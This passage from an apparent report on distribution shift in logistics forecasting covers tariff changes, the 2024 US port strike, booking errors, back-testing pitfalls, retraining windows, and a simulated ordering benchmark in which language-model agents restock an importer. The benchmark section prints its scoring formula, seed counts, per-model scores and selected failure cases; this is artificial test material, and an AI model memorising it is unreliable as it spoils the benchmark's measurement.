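Exemptions for particular products changed even when the headline rate did not. Global Trade Alert (2026), which tracks trade policy, counts 1,326 product codes on the original list of exceptions to the emergency tariffs. The government removed 84 copper and chemical codes in September 2025 and 158 wood codes in October, leaving 1,084. Hammond and Burkhart also record 407 products that became subject to the steel and aluminium tariffs on August 19. A forwarder's data may contain years of correct quotes for one of these products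 that all became outdated on the day its tariff changed.

Duty can also depend on the loading date. When the forced-labour duties began on July 24, 2026, goods already on their final leg to the US were exempt if they arrived by July 28, according to Mondaq. The August 2025 rates had a similar allowance that ran until October 5. Two identical containers that clear customs in the same hour can therefore owe different duties because one left port a few days earlier. A model needs the loading date to calculate duty only while such an allowance is in effect.

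Refunds change the recorded cost of shipments that arrived long ago. A customs official said in early October 2026 that the government had repaid $126 billion of the emergency duties, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026). If the importer in the example bought from China in late April 2025 and later recovered the duty, the final cost of the goods fell from $98,000 to $40,000. The Vietnamese goods would have cost $44,000 after a refund. The record now shows China as the cheaper choice for that month, not counting the cost of having $58,000 tied up for over a year.

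Developers should use the original duty in a model that predicts how much cash a customer needs when a container arrives, and the duty after refunds in one that compares what suppliers eventually cost. The original duty is provisional even without a court case, because US customs typically makes its final decision on the duty 314 days after the goods enter, according to The Procurement Lawyer.

If suspended port fees return, two sailings between the same ports could again differ in cost because of who owns the ships. The US and China have each suspended measures against the other's shipping, including special Chinese port fees on American ships. China's suspension runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026). Washington has extended its own pause too, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs,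 unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

### How much warning a tariff gives

How much notice companies get of a tariff depends partly on the law behind it. Under the emergency law, the Chinese rate rose twice within two days. Section 301, by contrast, requires an investigation and public comment. USTR opened the forced-labour cases on March 12, 2026, and proposed duties on June 2, more than seven weeks before they took effect. But it announced the final rates only one day ahead. It had proposed applying the lower rate of 10% to 14 economies, but the final decision gave that rate to more economies and softened the terms for several others.

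The switch in February 2026 was also abrupt. *Where Tariff Policy Stands Now*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, says customs announced on a Sunday that it would stop collecting the emergency duties by the start of Tuesday, February 24. It did so by deactivating their codes in the tariff schedule, so a customs template that was correct on Monday was out of date on Tuesday. Instructions for the replacement tariff came a few hours before it took effect. The replacement tariff's end date was foreseeable from the start, though, since its 150 days from February 24 would run out on July 24.

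An early announcement can also mislead. The president announced the end of the exemption for Chinese parcels on February 1, 2025, restored it on February 5 and ended it in May. Avalara gives a more recent example, a 50% duty on many Canadian goods that was due to start on August 19, 2026. The president suspended it on August 18, and it took effect on August 22. An agent that requoted every Canadian shipment using the first date would have been wrong for three days, and one that treated the suspension as lasting would have been wrong from August 22. The useful signal is the official notice currently in effect, including its start date and exceptions.

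### The port strike of October 2024

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, stopped work on the US East and Gulf Coasts. Fortune (2024) reported that the strike shut 14 ports, including hubs in New Jersey, Virginia and Texas. It lasted three days and ended with a provisional agreement on wages.

Counts of the ships left waiting vary. Xeneta's *Agreement reached to end US port strike* (2024) gives 44 ships in the queue early on October 4, with more than 120 on their way. Maritime Professional's *US Port Strike Leaves Huge Cargo Backlog In Its Wake* (2024) gives at least 54, and the trade paper AJOT reports estimates of 45 to 60. Some of the difference probably comes from when and where analysts counted. Shipping Australia (2024) lists 54 ships off the US coast and another 45 stalled at or near four ports in the Bahamas,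 the Dominican Republic, Jamaica and Colombia. An agent that tracked only American anchorages would have missed nearly half of these 99 ships. Other ships reportedly waited in Europe instead of crossing the Atlantic.

The data began to change months before the strike. DHL's *Extended U.S. port strike chaos averted* (2024) recounts that the dockworkers' six-year contract was to expire on September 30, so companies knew the date long in advance. Freight News reports that ports had handled unusually large volumes since the spring because importers brought goods in early. Some cargo moved to the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union. This was mainly a covariate shift. A model that treated the spring and summer volumes as normal growth would have counted early orders as extra demand.

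The strike made some actions impossible. A forwarder's records may show thousands of good results from unloading at New York, but that option was unavailable from October 1 to 3. This is the reverse of the problem with untried actions. The agent needs current information on which ports are open, because past results won't rule out a closed one.

A strike may close the usual backup port along with the main one. If New York is congested, sending a container through Virginia can be a sensible alternative, and a company's records may show that it works. In October 2024, the strike shut both. The remaining options depended on where the cargo was. An importer planning a shipment in August could route it through the West Coast, but that was of little use for a container already halfway across the Atlantic.

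The same number of waiting ships can mean a different delay during or after a strike than on an ordinary day. Liu and colleagues' arrival forecaster uses the number of ships at the destination port as an input. After the strike, 19 ships were waiting at New York and New Jersey, according to AJOT. On an ordinary day, a queue of 19 starts to shrink as soon as berths come free. During a strike it does not move, and afterwards how fast it shrinks depends on extra shifts and how many more ships are arriving. If the data do not record whether the port is working, this change is concept shift.

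### How long recovery took, and why past strikes teach little

Estimates of recovery time depend on what counts as recovery. The Port of Virginia expected normal operations within 24 hours of reopening its reservation system, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). Many experts cited by AJOT thought the backlog would take two or three weeks or more to clear. On the third day of the strike, the tracking company project44 said the industry already faced over a month of recovery. The company later reported in *Labor resumes at striking ports* (2024) that the number of ships waiting to berth had fallen by 60% in about a week.

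The effects abroad came later, because ships that queue off New York return late to Europe or Asia, and exporters there lose sailings after the American ports have reopened. The research firm Sea-Intelligence estimated the loss of shipping capacity at closer to a week than three days, PortNews reports. The *Journal of Commerce* found the problem worse at sea than on the docks. Capacity from northern Europe and the Mediterranean was already set to fall by 10% to 14% by the end of October, before any further delay from the strike. A forwarder in Rotterdam could therefore have seen its worst delays well after news coverage of the strike ended.

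Shipping Australia quotes a rule of thumb that each day of a strike causes about six days of disruption. A three-day strike would then cause about 18 days, which fits the two or three weeks that many experts expected. In an earlier case from project44, the disruption lasted much longer than the rule implies. West Coast dockworkers failed to turn up for one day in 2023, and the ports took three weeks to return to normal instead of six days. Waiting times rose by as much as 148%.

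These two cases are too few to show how recovery time depends on the length of a strike. Taken at face value, they suggest that a stoppage three times as long takes no longer to clear, but they differ in coast and season, and probably in how people judged that things were normal again. Maritime Professional calls the 2024 strike the industry's biggest stoppage in nearly half a century, so there is no recent event of the same size to add.

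Suppose a forwarder has 5,000 shipments that were late because of the October strike. They may give a precise picture of that strike, but they all share its length, season and settlement, so for predicting the next strike they are much closer to one example than to 5,000. If a developer splits them at random between training and testing, the test results will also overstate how well the model predicts delays in a new strike, because the model has already learned about this one from the training shipments.

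### Booking errors

A booking error gives the agent a false description of one shipment but doesn't change shipping conditions. If a booking lists an 8-tonne cargo as 0.8 tonnes, the cargo still needs a crane, truck and stowage position suited to 8 tonnes. The record may contain thousands of similar 8-tonne shipments, but the agent goes wrong because it looks up 0.8-tonne shipments instead.

Cargo inspections give some indication of how common faulty declarations are. *One in Ten Containers Fails Safety Check, WSC Warns* (Schuler, 2025) reports that 11.39% of inspected shipments had deficiencies in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The figure comes from the World Shipping Council, which represents container carriers. The deficiencies included undeclared or misdeclared dangerous goods, incorrect documents and poor packing.

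*WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*, published by the cargo handlers' association ICHCA, says the inspections took place in only seven countries and that the deficiencies concern only dangerous goods and marine pollutants. Most were physical problems rather than errors in the paperwork. Missing or wrong warning placards, container markings and stowage made up 90% of all discrepancies, according to BIFAlink (2025), a British freight forwarders' magazine.

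If the same proportion holds for the 11.39%, and each deficient shipment had one discrepancy, then discrepancies outside those three categories, including false or faulty papers, affected about 1.1% of inspected shipments. This rough figure covers dangerous goods and cannot be applied to bookings in general. Inspectors may pick containers that look suspicious, which would raise the rate. They also have little reason to notice a wrong port of destination or a misspelled consignee, so the figure would exclude many commercial errors.

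Some errors in customs data are deliberate. Mondaq's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2025) lists schemes that US customs said it had uncovered, including declaring goods below their value, using the wrong product code and claiming more than one exemption. It also lists transshipment, which in customs disputes means sending goods through a third country to hide their origin. These schemes are harder to catch than accidental errors, because someone who mistypes a weight usually leaves the correct one in another document, whereas someone who hides the origin of goods will try to make all the documents agree.

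Tariffs affect how much an importer can save by declaring a false origin. In the earlier example, declaring a $40,000 Chinese container as Vietnamese would have saved $54,000 in duty in late April 2025, when the two rates were 145% and 10%. From November 10, when both rates were 20%, it would have saved nothing. A new tariff can therefore shift trade and increase false entries at the same time, and a model trained in a quiet period may greatly underestimate how often declared origins are false.

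If 1% of bookings contained a mistake last year and 1% do now, with the same types in the same proportions, there has been no distribution shift, and the past data still describe the present correctly. But a booking can go wrong in a huge number of ways. Suppose it has 20 fields and each could plausibly contain any of 50 wrong values. That allows 1,000 different single errors and 475,000 combinations of two. A forwarder with 10,000 bookings a year and an error rate of 1% sees about 100 faulty bookings, so most of the possible errors will be missing from its past data.

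The forwarder's records may contain even fewer than that. If its system overwrites a wrong weight with the corrected one, the data lose both the error and the clue that exposed it. Keeping the original entry alongside the correction would preserve the example. Pooling records across companies would help with errors that each company rarely sees. BIFAlink describes a World Shipping Council programme in which carriers share anonymised booking data to find risky cargo, though its success depends on how much they are willing to share.

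An agent can detect an error unlike any it has seen before if the error makes two documents contradict each other. For example, a rule that compares the weights in the booking and the packing list will catch a mismatch whether the figures are 0.8 and 8 or 1.3 and 31. If both documents repeat the same error, the rule will miss it, and finding it requires a physical check, such as using a weighbridge or opening the container.

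### The three events compared

| | Tariff | Port strike | Booking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Cost of the same goods and the cheapest source; then the mix of orders | Which ports an agent can use; then waiting times and sailings | The description of one shipment, while the right action stays the same |
| Main kind of shift | Concept shift | Early orders are covariate shift; the closure may lie outside the support | None if error rates are steady, but a particular error may be new |
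| Duration | 34 days for the 145% rate, 150 days for the Section 122 tariff, no fixed end for others | Three days closed in 2024, then up to several weeks of backlog | Until someone corrects the entry |
| Warning time | Hours to months, with final details often late | Contract date known for years; length of the strike unknown | Usually none |
| Past examples | Dozens of US changes since 2025, each with its own rates and exceptions | None as large in nearly half a century; a few smaller stoppages | Many as a class, few or none of a given error |
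| Signal that reveals it | Official notice in effect, with start date and product list | Contract deadline, port status, ships at anchor | Conflict between documents, weighing or inspection |

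## Back-tests of forecasting and planning models across disruptions

A back-test runs a model or policy on past data as if the later outcomes were still unknown. A developer might fit an arrival model on shipments up to September 2024 and score its predictions for October, the month of the US port strike. The difference in accuracy between ordinary weeks and the strike weeks estimates how much the strike would have reduced the model's accuracy. Many published scores come from tests that mix earlier and later shipments, so they can't show this difference.

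### Random and time-ordered splits

Developers test a model on data held back from training. A random split chooses the held-back rows by chance, and a time-ordered split holds back the latest ones. If a random split holds back a fifth of a forwarder's 2024 shipments, about four-fifths of the shipments delayed by the October strike stay in the training data and inflate the test score. A time-ordered split at September 30 keeps all of them out of training.

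Rows that share an outcome make the problem worse. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (Pacheco, Martins and colleagues, 2026) audits two studies that predicted how long ships stay in port. The published dataset has 153,331 rows but covers 2,074 ship visits, because each load of cargo gets its own row. Nearly all rows from the same visit show the same length of stay. When Pacheco and colleagues split the rows at random, 1,597 of the 1,644 visits in the test set also appeared in the training set.

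They then rebuilt the model from one of the studies. When they split the rows at random, the model explained 82% of the variation in stays, close to the original study's 83%. It explained 20% when they kept all rows from each visit on the same side of the split. A lookup table that returned the average stay for the same port, berth and date scored 99.5% on the random split and about zero on the split by visit. All the data come from 2018, and neither split is chronological, so the fall from 82% to 20% shows how much of the model's score came from having rows from the same visit in both the training and test data. A test on later years could lower the score further if conditions had changed.

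Pacheco and colleagues also found that the published file contains no stay longer than 202 hours, although the port agency's records include stays of up to 21,427 hours. Some of the longest entries may be mistakes, but the published file cannot be used to test how a model handles a ship stuck for two weeks.

*TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial datasets that includes one on delivery times, compares random and time-ordered splits of the same size. Models generally did worse on later data, and the ranking of methods changed. XGBoost, a widely used method built on decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on later data. A method that looks up similar past cases did better relative to the others under random splits than under time-ordered ones. A forwarder that uses a random split to choose a model may therefore choose the wrong one.

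Holding back the newest data can make a model perform worse. Developers usually set aside a validation set, separate from the test set, to choose between versions of a model. If this set consists of the most recent shipments before the test period, the model has to learn from older ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the test set later in time but drew the validation set at random from the earlier period, and the models did better. But random validation sets also gave less stable results, so Cai and Ye propose a time-based alternative that leaves the newest data for training.

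Even a time-ordered split doesn't prevent leakage if a column reveals the outcome. DataCo, a public dataset of about 180,000 logistics orders, includes the delivery status and the actual number of shipping days, which are unknown when an order is placed. *EAGLE* (2026), which predicts late deliveries, removes both columns, along with a "late delivery risk" column whose correlation with the label was above 0.99.

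### Losses during the pandemic

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, provides one of the few cases with figures from before a shock, during it and after retraining. The company predicts whether an item is available in a particular store. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that its accuracy metric fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, as customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, eggs and other staples. Engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days and updated predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By early June the metric had risen to about 85%, recovering three-quarters of the loss.

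Retraining may not explain the whole recovery. Vanian describes the metric both as a measure of how many items shoppers find and as how often the model is correct. VentureBeat reported a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found at the beginning of March, which suggests that the two were closely related. An item that the app offered but the shopper could not find was a wrong prediction under either description. But restocked shelves would have raised the figure even if the model had not changed.

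*Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) compares vaccine forecasts before and after the start of COVID-19 and also finds significantly larger errors afterwards, even though the later forecasts had more training data. The errors grew most at the finest level of detail. Reconciliation adjusts detailed forecasts so that they add up to the totals, and after the pandemic began, some of these adjustments made forecasts worse. Two reconciliation methods still improved the forecasts for at least three-quarters of the series at every level.

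Shortages also distort the data that companies later use to retrain their models. When a shelf is empty, recorded sales are lower than what customers wanted to buy. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) recommends estimating the missing demand from recent sales rates and a model of how customers choose between products. A forwarder has the same problem if it records only the bookings that carriers accepted during a strike.

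Some of the relationships that shipping models use held through the pandemic. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) fits models of ships' fuel use on data from 2019 and 2020 and tests them on 2021. For dry bulk ships, every fitted model came within a few percentage points of the reported total, and errors for container ships were slightly larger. The models closest to engineering theory tended to do best. A ship's fuel needs at a given speed depend on physics that a pandemic does not change. However, the training data included the pandemic's first year, so this was an easier test than Instacart faced.

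Freight rates depend much more on what shippers and carriers decide, but some forecasts of them have also been accurate. *Transportation Marketplace Rate Forecast Using Signature Transform* (2024) reports errors in live use of about 1% one week ahead and 5% twelve weeks ahead, against an industry standard of 15%. Its examples include forecasts made on June 25, 2022. The figures come from the model's developers and don't isolate its performance during a sudden shock, so they are weak evidence of how it would have handled a tariff that rose twice in two days.

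### Retraining on short and long windows

Updating a model with recent data can improve its predictions a great deal when old relations stop holding. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) predicts delivery times for a company's purchase orders. A model that was never updated scored 0.54, while one that was updated continually and retrained when a detector found concept drift scored 0.70. Of three ways to choose the retraining data, using the most recent batch worked best.

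That favours a short training window, the span of recent data used to fit the model. But a short window also has drawbacks. Suppose containers at a port usually wait two days for a truck, and for 15 days a strike raises the wait to eight days. A forwarder uses a model whose forecast is the average wait over its training window, and refits it every day.

| Prediction on | Actual wait | Ten-day window | 60-day window |
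|---|---|---|---|
| First day of long waits | 8 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Eleventh day of long waits | 8 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| First day back to normal | 2 days | 8 days | 3.5 days |
| Eleventh day back to normal | 2 days | 2 days | 3.5 days |

The model with the ten-day window adapts much faster, but it is off by six days on the day waits return to normal. The model with the 60-day window is off by only a day and a half then, but it stays that far off for more than six weeks. If three containers arrive each day, the short window holds 30 cases and the long one 180, so random variation makes the short-window average about 2.4 times as uncertain. The example also assumes that the forwarder learns each wait immediately. In practice, the newest containers are still waiting, so both models adapt later.

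*SynForecast* (2026) tests a lasting change instead of a temporary one. It generates panels of 300 artificial monthly series, adds a sudden jump at a chosen point, and compares forecasts with and without the jump. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but made large errors when the jump fell inside those months. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost only a little accuracy when the jump was at least six months old. When the jump was exactly six months old, it performed far better than the other methods. Smoothing methods of this kind give recent months more weight, so a company can keep a long history without treating all of it as equally relevant.

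*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply chain forecasts, chooses among data windows of 30, 60, 90 and 180 days by weighing error on recent data against the computation required. It favours shorter windows after sudden changes and longer ones after gradual changes. Port strikes are difficult for this method because it will favour a short window until the day the ports reopen, and the recent data don't show when that will be.

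There may also be too few new cases to train on. A practitioner interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) recalled that her team knew conditions had changed during COVID-19, but "we don't have enough data to train new models". Even after a team starts retraining, the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready, a delay that *When to Retrain* (2026) says theoretical work typically ignores. The US port strike lasted three days, so a company that needed a week to collect data and release a new model would have released it after the dockworkers returned to work.

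A quicker option is to leave the model alone and change the rule that acts on its predictions. Instacart says it did this during the pandemic. Its models adapted slowly to abrupt changes, so staff adjusted the in-stock probability an item needed before the app would offer it. They could vary this threshold by retailer, place and product type. A forwarder could likewise add several days to every predicted wait at a struck port and remove the addition when the port reopens. Someone still has to judge how many days to add, but undoing that decision is easier than removing strike data from a trained model.

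### Ordering policies in unfamiliar states

A control policy can fail more damagingly than a forecaster because each action affects the situation it faces next. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, using policies that decide how much stock to buy. In simulations with steady demand, stock levels stayed within a narrow range during training. The policies made good ordering decisions within that range, but outside it some ordered more when they already had more stock.

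The researchers, who work at Amazon, then ran a test with real sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain and simulated prices and costs. They trained the policies on data from the first 42 weeks of 2013, which contain no Christmas. The test data started in January 2014 and covered more than three years, including several Christmases and the April 2016 earthquake. The researchers drew 200 training sets at each of several sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000 products, and trained a policy on each set.

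Some of the policies failed to control their stock levels. In one run, a policy already held more stock than necessary, and the surge in demand after the earthquake pushed it further from the range covered in its training. It then kept increasing its orders as its stock grew. For one product, the policy's orders were sensible when stock was between about 0 and 300 units but essentially random above that.

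With 100 training products, the median policy earned a reward of 2,119, but runaway policies pulled the mean down to about minus 4.4 billion. With 10,000 products, the median was 2,240 and the mean 2,232. The larger samples came from the same 42 weeks, which included neither Christmas nor an earthquake, so the policies became safer by seeing a greater variety of products. A forwarder with only a few lanes could not get that variety from its own data.

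To prevent the failures, Maggiar and colleagues used a result from inventory theory. An extra unit in stock should reduce the next order, but by no more than one unit. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a policy broke this rule or a related one. The penalised policies were much less prone to runaway buying. In ordinary conditions, their median reward was 0.7% higher than without the penalty when trained on 100 products, and practically the same when trained on 10,000.

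The penalty applies only to stock levels that a policy reaches in training, so it does not guarantee good orders at other levels. It also requires a rule that stays true during the disruption. A comparable rule in freight would be that holding more unused space should never lead a policy to book more. Such a rule is harder to think of for choosing between two ports, since the better port can change from week to week.

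### When predicting delays beats sorting by value

A delay forecast is useful to a forwarder only if it improves someone's decisions. Li (2026), in *When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?*, considers a manager who has time to check a tenth of all shipments. Li measures the stakes for each shipment by multiplying its value by the number of days it is late, so a $50,000 shipment that is two days late counts ten times as much as a $1,000 shipment ten days late.

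The manager could check the most valuable shipments without using a model. Li compares this with ranking shipments by their value multiplied by a model's delay prediction. The test uses three public datasets: SCMS (procurement shipments), DataCo, and Olist (Brazilian online orders). Each captured share below is the share of the total at stake that the checked shipments account for.

| Dataset | Shipments | Late rate over six successive periods | Captured by value alone | Captured by predicted delay × value | Difference, with 95% interval |
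|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCMS | 10,324 | 2.0% to 16.4% | 54.7% | 49.3% | −5.5 points (−11.8 to +1.7) |
| DataCo | 180,519 | 57.0% to 58.0% | 22.2% | 32.3% | +10.1 points (+9.7 to +10.4) |
| Olist | 96,470 | 4.5% to 17.2% | 46.4% | 41.5% | −4.9 points (−7.3 to −2.9) |

The model clearly helped on DataCo and clearly hurt on Olist, while its effect on SCMS is uncertain. Li links the difference to how predictable the delays were. The model explained 27% of the variation in delays on DataCo and none on the other two. But DataCo is also the only dataset with a stable late rate, and three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. One of the model's main inputs on DataCo was the planned delivery time, and Li measures delay from the planned date. The model may therefore have learned mainly which promised times were too short, which is useful but would not help much in a strike.

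Li used rolling-origin evaluation, testing the model on five successive periods and training it each time only on earlier data. In the Olist data, the late rate peaked at 17.2% and ended at 6.1%. A random split would have put shipments from the worst period into the training data, giving the model information that no manager had at the time. Li did not run a random split, so the study doesn't measure how much it would have inflated the model's scores.

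An earlier version of the SCMS analysis kept only shipments with a purchase-order date. This excluded 5,732 of the 10,324 shipments, including every one from a regional distribution centre. Li restored them because a result for the remaining 44% would not have described the whole operation.

Ranking by predicted delay alone captured 14.6% on SCMS and 14.4% on Olist, far less than sorting by value. Li also gave valuable shipments more weight in training so that the model would focus on costly errors, but this lowered the captured share by about three points on SCMS and Olist and made practically no difference on DataCo. In freight, a cheap part can stop a factory. Value multiplied by days late would then badly understate the loss, and sorting by value would look better than it should.

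### Missing tests of recent shocks

A limited search found no study that fitted a logistics model to data from before the 2025 tariffs, the Red Sea diversions or the 2024 port strike and then tested it on data from afterwards. Companies may well have run such tests on their own data without publishing them.

The closest published material on the tariffs is about forecasting from news. *FinEvolveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, includes a transport case from late May 2025, two weeks after the US and China cut their tariffs. On May 26, news reports described ships as nearly full for the rest of the month and freight rates as rising sharply, as Chinese exporters sent goods they had held back. On May 30, news reports said US goods imports had fallen by a record 19.8% in April. A model that relied on the April figure would have predicted weak demand just as ships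 were filling up.

When records of a disruption are incomplete, researchers often simulate the missing parts. *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption* (Xu, Klibi and Montreuil, 2026) studies how firms short of transport can find outside carriers. The researchers trained a model to predict what carriers can do and tested it on three American regions left out of training, so they split the data by place instead of time. The carriers are real firms, and the shortages are based on seven past disruptions. But the researchers had to simulate which carriers were available and what they would offer, because a carrier's terms are known only after someone requests a quote.

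With 80 requests for quotes per disruption, the method achieved 19% to 43% of the savings possible with full information, compared with 2% to 6% for random search. The test on new regions is evidence that the model can rank unfamiliar carriers. The savings depend on the simulated offers, and carriers in a real shortage might have less free space or charge much more.

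## Agents in simulated supply disruptions

Unlike a back-test on past shipments, a simulation can show the effects of an action that no company has tried, and it can put several agents through exactly the same disruption. But its results depend on the rules its designers wrote, and those rules may leave out much of what happens in a real supply chain.

### Twenty-six weekly orders from Asia

*STOCKTAKE*, the simulated ordering task from July 2026, puts a language-model agent in charge of restocking for a European electronics importer that ships from Asia. The agent starts with 80 units of one product and, each week for 26 weeks, decides how many more to order. Customers want about 20 units a week, though this changes. The agent's goal is to keep total cost down over the whole period.

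At normal rates, shipping costs $4 a unit via Suez and $6 around the Cape. Each unit costs $1 a week to hold, whether in the warehouse or at sea. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the following week and bypasses the port, but the agent can fly in only 20 units a week. A missed sale costs $20, so flying in a unit that a customer wants is cheaper than losing the sale. Ordering it by sea early enough is usually much cheaper still.

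Six things can go wrong: demand can change, the cheapest supplier can fail, freight rates can jump, the destination port can become congested, batches can arrive with defects, and the canal can close. The agent sees only a weekly report with signs of each, not their true state. One sign is the wait for a berth, which averages about one day when the port is clear and 16 days when it is congested. Some signs mislead by design. The supplier's scorecard makes the supplier look one step healthier than it is, and canal traffic drops as far in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent can pay $30 to learn the canal's true state and $25 to learn the supplier's.

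The agent's orders never affect the six factors. A number called a seed fixes all 26 weeks of events in advance, so every agent given the same seed faces the same closures and the same misleading signs. The researchers chose 50 seeds from a pool of 200, leaving out those where reading the signs made little difference to cost. Of the 50, 12 contain short, separate disruptions, 15 contain weeks of port congestion that overlap with a rise in demand, and 23 contain three or more disruptions at once.

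### How the score works

The score places each agent between two computer policies that face the same seed. The lower one ignores every warning sign. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed target:

target = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

Here μ is average weekly demand, σ is its usual variation, and L is the number of weeks an order has to cover (three at sea plus one until the next order). The safety factor z reflects how much more a missed sale costs than a week of storage. The policy always ships via Suez from the same supplier.

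The upper policy gets the same weekly reports as the agent. It keeps a probability for every possible state of each factor and updates it with Bayes' rule after each report. It then simulates about 200 futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Because the sampled futures differ from run to run, the researchers use its average cost over 20 runs.

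score = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of Bayesian policy)

On seed 1, the simple rule, which ignores the signs, cost $9,101 and the Bayesian policy cost $6,932, so reading the signs well could save $2,169. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, saving $562 of that amount, for a score of 0.26. A negative score means the agent spent more than the simple rule. A score above 1 means it spent less than the Bayesian policy, which is possible because the best decision on the available information can still turn out badly. This happened in 33 of the 196 scored runs.

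Some earlier tests compared agents with a reference policy that had access to hidden facts, so an agent might have done poorly only because it lacked those facts. The Bayesian policy gets only the observations that the agent gets. However, it is also given the exact probabilities that disruptions will start and end, while the agent gets a description in words. This difference may explain part of the gap between them.

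### Correct diagnoses and costly orders

The agent must explain every order in writing. The researchers had another language model record which of the six factors the agent named as a current problem in each explanation, then compared these labels with the true events. The delay in the table is averaged only over disruptions that the agent named at some point.

| Model | Disruptions named | Delay before naming | Average score | Cheaper than simple rule |
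|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 seeds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 seeds |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 seeds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 seeds |

The models noticed disruptions about equally often and usually within a week, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were slightly quicker to name a problem than the other two, but still did worse on average than the rule that used no signs of disruption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the rule on more than half the seeds, so its poor average comes from large losses on some of the others.

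More complicated disruptions did not always lead to worse scores. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.86 on seeds with several disruptions at once and 0.21 on seeds with short, separate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best during long port congestion, averaging 0.70, and worst when several disruptions coincided, averaging 0.33.

The explanations show how an agent can identify a disruption and still order badly. On seed 1, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. Claude Sonnet 5 reported severe congestion as the wait grew in week 16 and skipped its sea order that week to wait for conditions to ease. Its later orders got stuck at the congested port. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it treated 104 units in transit as four or five weeks of cover and ordered nothing. It noted in the same explanation that ships were waiting 15 days for a berth.

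The agent ended each week from 21 to 24 with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. When the congestion cleared in week 25, the delayed orders all arrived at once. The Bayesian policy had kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port recovered. An escalation rule could have brought in a person after two weeks without stock.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made nearly the opposite mistake on seed 25, where the canal closed in weeks 4 and 5. It recognised the closure in week 4 and correctly reported the reopening in week 6. In the meantime it fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in some stock and ordered 80 units by sea. It already had 117 units in transit, so the total was nearly ten weeks of normal demand. High costs continued through week 8, and the agent finished with a score of −1.45.

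These are two selected cases, but other figures suggest that such mistakes were common. Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped ordering on seed 1, overspent on other seeds. It did worse than the simple rule on nine seeds, and on each of them it spent more on air freight than the gap between its total cost and the rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so the agent was mostly overpaying for protection against real problems.

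GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. It never locked in its freight rate on 87% of the seeds where rates spiked, and never ordered an inspection on 63% of the seeds with defective batches, even though it named both problems in its explanations. It still had the best average score, which suggests that leaving a remedy unused can cost less than overusing it. The researchers did not break down costs this way for Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the explanation for their negative scores is based on reading individual runs.

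### What the ordering task leaves open

During long port congestion, 34% to 43% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis still ended with unmet demand. Severity, rather than a failure to act, explains part of this, because severe weeks are easier to notice and harder to get through. Claude Sonnet 5 ran short in 34% of the disrupted weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed, and Grok 4.5 in 24% and 12%. Sea orders also take at least three weeks, so a shortage may come from a decision made before the disruption began.

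The share of disruptions a model named does not measure false alarms, because it excludes problems named in calm weeks. An agent that listed all six factors every week would have named every disruption without delay. An agent that reports trouble too often could be expensive for a company that pays for every response.

Each model ran only once on each seed, so the score on any single seed could change in a second run, but the large differences in average scores are unlikely to be due to chance. The data are artificial and cover one product and one set of instructions. The runs date from July 2026, so they do not cover models released later.

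The agent's instructions describe each kind of disruption in advance, including that the canal may close for a short or a long time, that a false alarm looks the same as a closure for one week, and that a congested port holds goods back. The agent doesn't know when these events will happen, but it never faces a kind of event that it hasn't been told about, so the test does not cover missing support. An unforeseen kind of disruption might be harder to notice and to handle.

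### Different orders from identical runs

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026) measures how much an agent's decisions vary when nothing else changes. It uses the Beer Game, with language-model agents as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. In each of 25 weeks, every agent decides how much to order from the stage above it. Shipments typically take two weeks. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which rises from 4 units a week to 8 after the fourth week and stays there. Agents incur costs for holding stock and for orders they cannot fill on time.

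When people play the game, a small rise in customer demand usually causes much larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is the classical bullwhip effect. When agents played the same game 30 times with the same demand, instructions and model, their orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew from the retailer towards the factory and from earlier weeks to later ones. The researchers call this growth agent bullwhip.

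With σ²(k, t) as the variance across runs of the orders that stage k places in week t, agent bullwhip occurs if either of these holds:

σ²(k, t) > σ²(k − 1, t)

σ²(k, t + 1) > σ²(k, t)

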